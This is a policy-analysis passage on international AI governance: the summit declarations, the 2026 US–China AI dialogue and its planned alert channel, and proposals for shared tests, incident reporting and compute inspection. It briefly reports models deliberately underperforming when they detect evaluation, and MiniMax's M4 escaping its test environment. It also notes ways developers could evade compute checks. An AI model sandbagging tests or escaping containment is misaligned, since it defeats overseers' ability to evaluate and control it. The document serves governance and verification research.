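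No Chinese signatory published a framework, while nine of eleven American ones did, and this is the hardest difference to explain. State ties may have made Chinese companies less willing to discuss dangers in public. But American developers also had more customers and investors asking for such documents, and by 2026 they had to comply with Californian law. G42 has closer state ties than any of the three Chinese signatories, yet it published on time, when it needed American chips. Pressure from outside a company's home government may therefore matter more than who owns the company.

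## International agreements that depend on company commitments

Since 2023, governments have signed declarations at AI summits, opened a dialogue between the United States and China, and founded an intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai. None of these arrangements is known to oblige a government to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. They leave safety to the companies or call for governments to warn each other when something goes wrong. A foreign government that wants to rely on a promise from Zhipu or G42 therefore has to judge whether the company's home state will enforce it, and how anyone abroad would find out if the company broke it.

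### Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, ended with a declaration from about thirty governments, including the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American non-profit that warns of extinction from superhuman AI, includes this line. The declaration set no limits on models but gave developers a special responsibility for testing them.

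The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to linking company promises to government ones. AI companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to set thresholds for severe risks. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds, with proposals due before the next summit in Paris. If those had been set, a foreign government could have asked a company why its limit was looser than the shared one. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia signed the ministers' statement, but China did not, so Zhipu's promise did not have its own government's endorsement.

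Countries at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 did not agree on shared thresholds. China and about sixty others signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

More than 80 countries, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026. It attracted more signatures because it required less of the signatories, and was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Leading developers made new commitments to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. The language tests could make models safer, since safeguards often work less well outside English, but neither commitment sets out when a company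 should hold back a model.

These declarations give other states little to enforce. When Zhipu missed its Seoul deadline, British or Korean diplomats could have complained to the Chinese government, but it had never promised that Zhipu would publish anything.

### The US–China dialogue

Under President Biden, American officials pressed China for talks on AI and at first got "essentially a cold shoulder", a participant recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. Beijing agreed after concluding that the world expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside. The two governments met once on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

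The talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, but gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, hinted at a broader aim when he urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off". Concordia AI's newsletter collected these statements in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

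In September the US and Chinese governments moved from discussing possible talks to planning a warning system. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump played down expectations before meeting Xi in Washington, saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

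Both governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Their official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while China's State Council said "in" November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese text still called the subject AI.

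The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). Analysts cited by CBS News still valued the working groups that the US and Chinese governments set up, because regular contact could keep a dispute from escalating.

| Meeting in 2026 | Outcome on AI | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start a dialogue | Agenda and participants |
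| Washington, September | Regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident and who receives the alert |
| Shenzhen, November | Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails"; Xi called for closer coordination | What the guardrails are |

Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, no public statement had explained who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert.

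Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for more coordination to keep AI under human control. It lists no new AI agreement and doesn't mention whether the November exchange took place. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

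### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has put more institutional effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization, which does not include the United States. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI organisation in July 2025, and 29 states, none of them a major Western democracy, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Graylin and colleagues list Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Cuba among the reported founders.

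The organisation's known programme concerns access to AI. Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, along with cooperation centres for Southeast Asia and Africa. The published accounts describe no obligation for members to test models, report incidents or restrain developers. In his speech the next day, Xi called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but the organisation has announced no such systems.

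China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 covers safety more fully. It calls for "a widely recognized safety governance framework" and encourages countries to assess risks, test models and share information about threats. These are recommendations to other governments and to industry. The plan has no thresholds, deadlines or penalties, so a Chinese company could ignore its safety passages without putting China in breach of any obligation.

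The emphasis on access probably reflects what most members want. Few have a frontier developer to regulate, but many lack computing power and trained engineers. When the UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, governments put capacity building first, while most non-government groups that made submissions ranked safety first.

One common view is that China wants to use the organisation to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Another is that the organisation complements UN plans for training and affordable computing. Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intent and the second about what the organisation does, and recommends that outsiders seek observer status. Observers could see early which technical standards China promotes, but they would gain no right to inspect a Chinese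 laboratory. Russia has already collected foreign signatories for its own ethics code. Membership offers it another forum and requires no known change at Sber or Yandex.

### Easier to deliver, harder to check

A government with close ties to its AI companies can keep an international promise about AI more easily than a government without such ties. Suppose China promised that no Chinese developer would publish the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons. Officials could enforce this by refusing to register a developer's chatbots or by calling its managers. Abu Dhabi could enforce the same promise through G42's chairman. An American president has less control. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and stayed in business, and a general limit on model releases would probably need an act of Congress.

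A government's power over its AI companies matters only when the government wants to use it. China did not make Zhipu publish its overdue safety framework, and Abu Dhabi did not make its own research institute publish one. A promise between governments might change their priorities, because a breach would then embarrass the state as well as the company, but the Seoul summit did not put that pressure on China.

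The same ties make promises harder to check. In most democracies, a journalist, an employee, a plaintiff's lawyer or an outside tester can expose a breach, and none of them answers to the government or to the others. If they all need one government's permission, that government can silence them all.

Suppose, as an invented example, that four sources each have a 30% chance of exposing a given breach. If they are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one exposes it is about 76%. If the four always expose or miss a breach together, that chance is only 30%, the same as for a single source.

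| Invented case | Chance of exposure | Penalty needed to deter a breach worth $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent sources | 76% | About $132 million |
| Three linked sources and one independent one | 51% | About $196 million |
| Four linked sources | 30% | About $333 million |

The last column is the gain divided by the chance of exposure, on the assumption that the company cares only about money. The middle row is the most useful for diplomacy. Adding one source that the home government cannot silence raises the chance of exposure from 30% to 51%, while adding more sources that the government controls would not change it.

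No country fits either extreme. American journalists often rely on the same employees who talk to lawyers, so those sources are partly linked. In China, foreign testers of open-weight models are still a source that the government does not control. But they can learn only what the released model does, not whether the company ran the tests it promised before release. They would also lose access to the strongest models' weights if China's planned export controls kept those weights in the country.

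Foreign governments also face a problem that domestic critics don't, because the official body that knows most about a breach may belong to the state that made the promise. CAICT, for example, knows which companies made the two coding models it rated high-risk, but has not published the companies' names. If China had promised other governments that it would keep such models off the market, CAICT's ministry would have a reason to keep the names secret.

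### Would Beijing keep its word?

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, argues that China treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. He made this argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations published before the May summit. By his account, the United States sent technical experts to Geneva in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. He put China about eight months behind in AI and thought it would reject any limit that stopped it from catching up. He wrote that any agreement it did sign would be "impossible to verify".

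He also gives a historical reason. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first crisis communication and nuclear test agreements nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had frightened both sides. Chinese leaders have had no such experience.

McGuire therefore recommends a narrow dialogue on safety and much tighter chip controls, which would extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He reasons that China would then want limits on American systems, and would comply for fear that superior American AI would detect cheating. This is hard to reconcile with his claim about verification. If better AI could expose breaches, verification is difficult but not impossible, and it would be worth working out which breaches outsiders can already detect.

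Tighter export controls could also make Chinese models less safe. Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they have less computing power for testing because they are short of it overall. They have an interest in blaming the controls, but a developer short of chips might well cut safety tests before it cut training runs.

MIRI's memo gives a more hopeful picture of Beijing. It quotes China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, who said in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned in 2025 against reckless competition between countries. The statements show that concern about AI risk has reached senior officials and lasted several years. But MIRI set out to collect encouraging statements, and a government can make them without giving anything up. Letting a foreign team test an unreleased Chinese model would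 be stronger evidence because it would require a concession.

In the nuclear understanding of 2024, both countries accepted a promise they couldn't verify, since neither can inspect the software in the other's nuclear command system. But McGuire considers nuclear weapons a special case, the only military use in which both governments would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. A limit on commercial models would require each country to give up more, which would increase the temptation to cheat.

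### Small steps that need little trust

Graylin agrees with the sceptics about China's motives but draws a different conclusion. He judges an arrangement by whether it improves on the current situation and gives each side something new to check. Three proposals meet this standard: a shared vocabulary for AI incidents, a set of safety tests that both countries recognise, and a trial in which the United States conditionally removes a few non-sensitive Chinese companies from its restriction lists. All three are limited, and the United States could put the companies back on the lists.

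His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had been manoeuvring dangerously close together, and the two navies agreed on signals, safe distances and regular meetings to review incidents. They remained adversaries and did not have to agree about the Cold War to do this.

The sea agreement is a good precedent for AI incidents that cross a border, such as an agent attacking foreign computers, but a poor one for accidents inside a laboratory. When two warships nearly collide, both crews see it, but if a model escapes from a test environment in Hangzhou or San Francisco, the other country may see nothing.

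Several Chinese scholars favour a similar approach. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggests technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. She worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the nuclear understanding to Britain, France and Russia.

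### Divided bureaucracies

Even sincere leaders would need officials who can carry out an agreement. Asia Society argues that both governments have an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand frontier models have little power and the powerful agencies can't evaluate the models. In the United States, CAISI knows how to test models but can't block a release. The Treasury leads the dialogue because the talks grew out of trade negotiations, but Bessent has only a small staff for them. In China, the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the security services and the army all have a stake, but none is clearly in charge of judging frontier risks. CnAISDA has the scientists but no known power over companies.

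Asia Society attributes the collapse of the Geneva talks after the change of American president mainly to staffing, since diplomats and security officials ran them without technical institutions behind them. McGuire's account is less even-handed, because he remembers the American experts as well prepared. Both accounts could be right if experts attended but had no institution to continue the work after January 2025.

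The trade talks of 2026 suggest that divided bureaucracies are only part of the problem, and that officials find time for a subject when their leaders expect something from it. Trade also involves many rival agencies, yet the Board of Trade, which the two presidents also agreed on in May, held its first meeting on 13 November, with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side to discuss. However, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want quick results.

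### Would Washington keep its word?

Many Chinese participants have the same doubt about the United States. The people Graylin met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but did not expect Washington to honour an agreement. They have some evidence for this doubt. The Geneva channel ended when the administration that opened it left office. Trump also left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, which China had also signed, and in November 2026 the United States announced tighter limits on Chinese access to AI chips three days before Trump met Xi. The chip limits made safety talks easier for Chinese critics to dismiss, although they broke no AI agreement.

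Some of the distrust concerns who writes the rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incidents, testing and red-teaming, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also warns against using AI safety as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

American critics, in turn, worry that a joint safety standard could make political censorship look respectable, because Chinese regulators often use "safety" to mean control of information. A narrow agreement on weapons and cyberattacks would avoid much of this problem. Graylin's contacts thought regulators would be more receptive to proposals about terrorists and criminals than to proposals about AI escaping human control, even though Xi often speaks about human control.

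### Shared tests

Both countries could verify what a particular model can do by each running a test they both recognise and comparing scores. This is easiest with open weights, since testers can run the model themselves, remove its filters and train it further. For models that run only on a company's servers, testers would need the company's cooperation and would have to trust that it had given them the model it planned to release.

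Biological and chemical weapons may be the best subjects to start with, because neither government wants criminals to have them. Cyberattacks are harder, since each country accuses the other of hacking and may want the same capabilities for itself. The benchmark for hacking ability is classified under the American executive order of June 2026. The US Energy Department's nuclear agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top secret environment since April 2024. The United States could hardly give China such tests, but the two sides could share less sensitive ones, or exchange only their methods, as Bessent proposes.

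Developers could also train a model to do well on known questions. TC260's latest framework acknowledges that models may deliberately perform worse when they detect an evaluation. A good result may therefore only mean that the testers failed to find a dangerous ability, whereas a bad result proves that the model has it.

### Incident reporting

The planned alert channel could prevent misunderstandings even if it verifies very little. A government that learns within hours that an agent has escaped a foreign company's control is less likely to treat the damage as an attack. It can also compare the warning with what it sees on its own networks. If an American agent attacked Chinese hospitals and no alert arrived, Beijing would know that Washington had either missed the incident or hidden it.

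Outsiders know that MiniMax's M4 model escaped its test environment because the company chose to disclose the incident. It is unclear whether the planned channel would require China to report such an incident inside a company, or whether it would count as one that threatens national security.

Each government must also hear from its own companies before it can warn the other. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither rule requires them to tell the US Treasury, which leads the dialogue. Chinese officials can demand information faster, but a company that fears punishment has reason to delay. A useful agreement would define which incidents companies must report, set a deadline in hours and protect companies that report promptly.

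### Inspecting computing power

Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge whether a company is keeping a promise. A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and several weeks or months. Huawei's new Atlas 950 system, for example, links up to 8,192 of the company's chips. Inspectors can use the number of chips, their speed and how long they were available to calculate the most computation a developer could have used.

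In a hypothetical cluster, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second run at 40% of capacity. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and in about 29 days they pass a total of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer that claims to have trained only small models on them would have to explain how else it used them.

Inspectors cannot tell what a model can do by counting chips, however. Better training methods let developers get more from the same hardware, and a company could split the work between sites or build on another developer's open weights. Chinese frontier developers still train largely on foreign chips that they reach through partners abroad, according to Graylin, so inspectors who visited only data centres in China would miss much of the work. The host country or the chip exporter could check the overseas sites.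 American export rules already require overseas data centres to investigate their customers, though the aim is to limit China's access to chips rather than to verify a safety promise.

Both governments would dislike inspections of sites also used for military or intelligence work. Remote measurements of electricity use, or chips that record their own activity, would be less intrusive, but the results would be easier to falsify unless inspectors could check the equipment.

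### Duties on states instead of companies

A treaty could require each government to ensure that no developer under its control releases a model above an agreed danger threshold. A government could not then excuse a breach by blaming the company. This would suit China and the Gulf better than another company pledge because it puts the duty on governments, which can order companies to comply. It would also close the gap left by the Seoul summit, where Zhipu made a commitment but the Chinese government did not.

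Several people whom Graylin met in Shanghai suggested, without prompting, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. States declare their nuclear material to the agency, and its inspectors measure it, take samples and look for discrepancies. The inspectors don't answer to the government they are inspecting, so they add the kind of independent source that raised the chance of exposure in the invented example. But uranium is physical and hard to produce, while anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them onto a few hard drives. AI inspectors would do better to concentrate on large data centres and tests before release than to try to track every copy.

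Other governments could easily verify that a state had passed the required law, named a responsible agency and published its licensing decisions, but it would be harder to tell whether officials had quietly excused a favoured company. Giving inspectors the right to test a few models of their choice each year, including unreleased ones, would help, because the home government could not steer them towards the safest models.

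No government has offered this. In the United States, it would also need support from the current president, who rejects global regulation, or from a successor, and probably from the Senate. In the meantime, talks between officials can still provide some information. According to former American officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), even meetings that produce no agreement give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China presumably learns something too, and both countries can use what they learn to compete as well as to prevent accidents.
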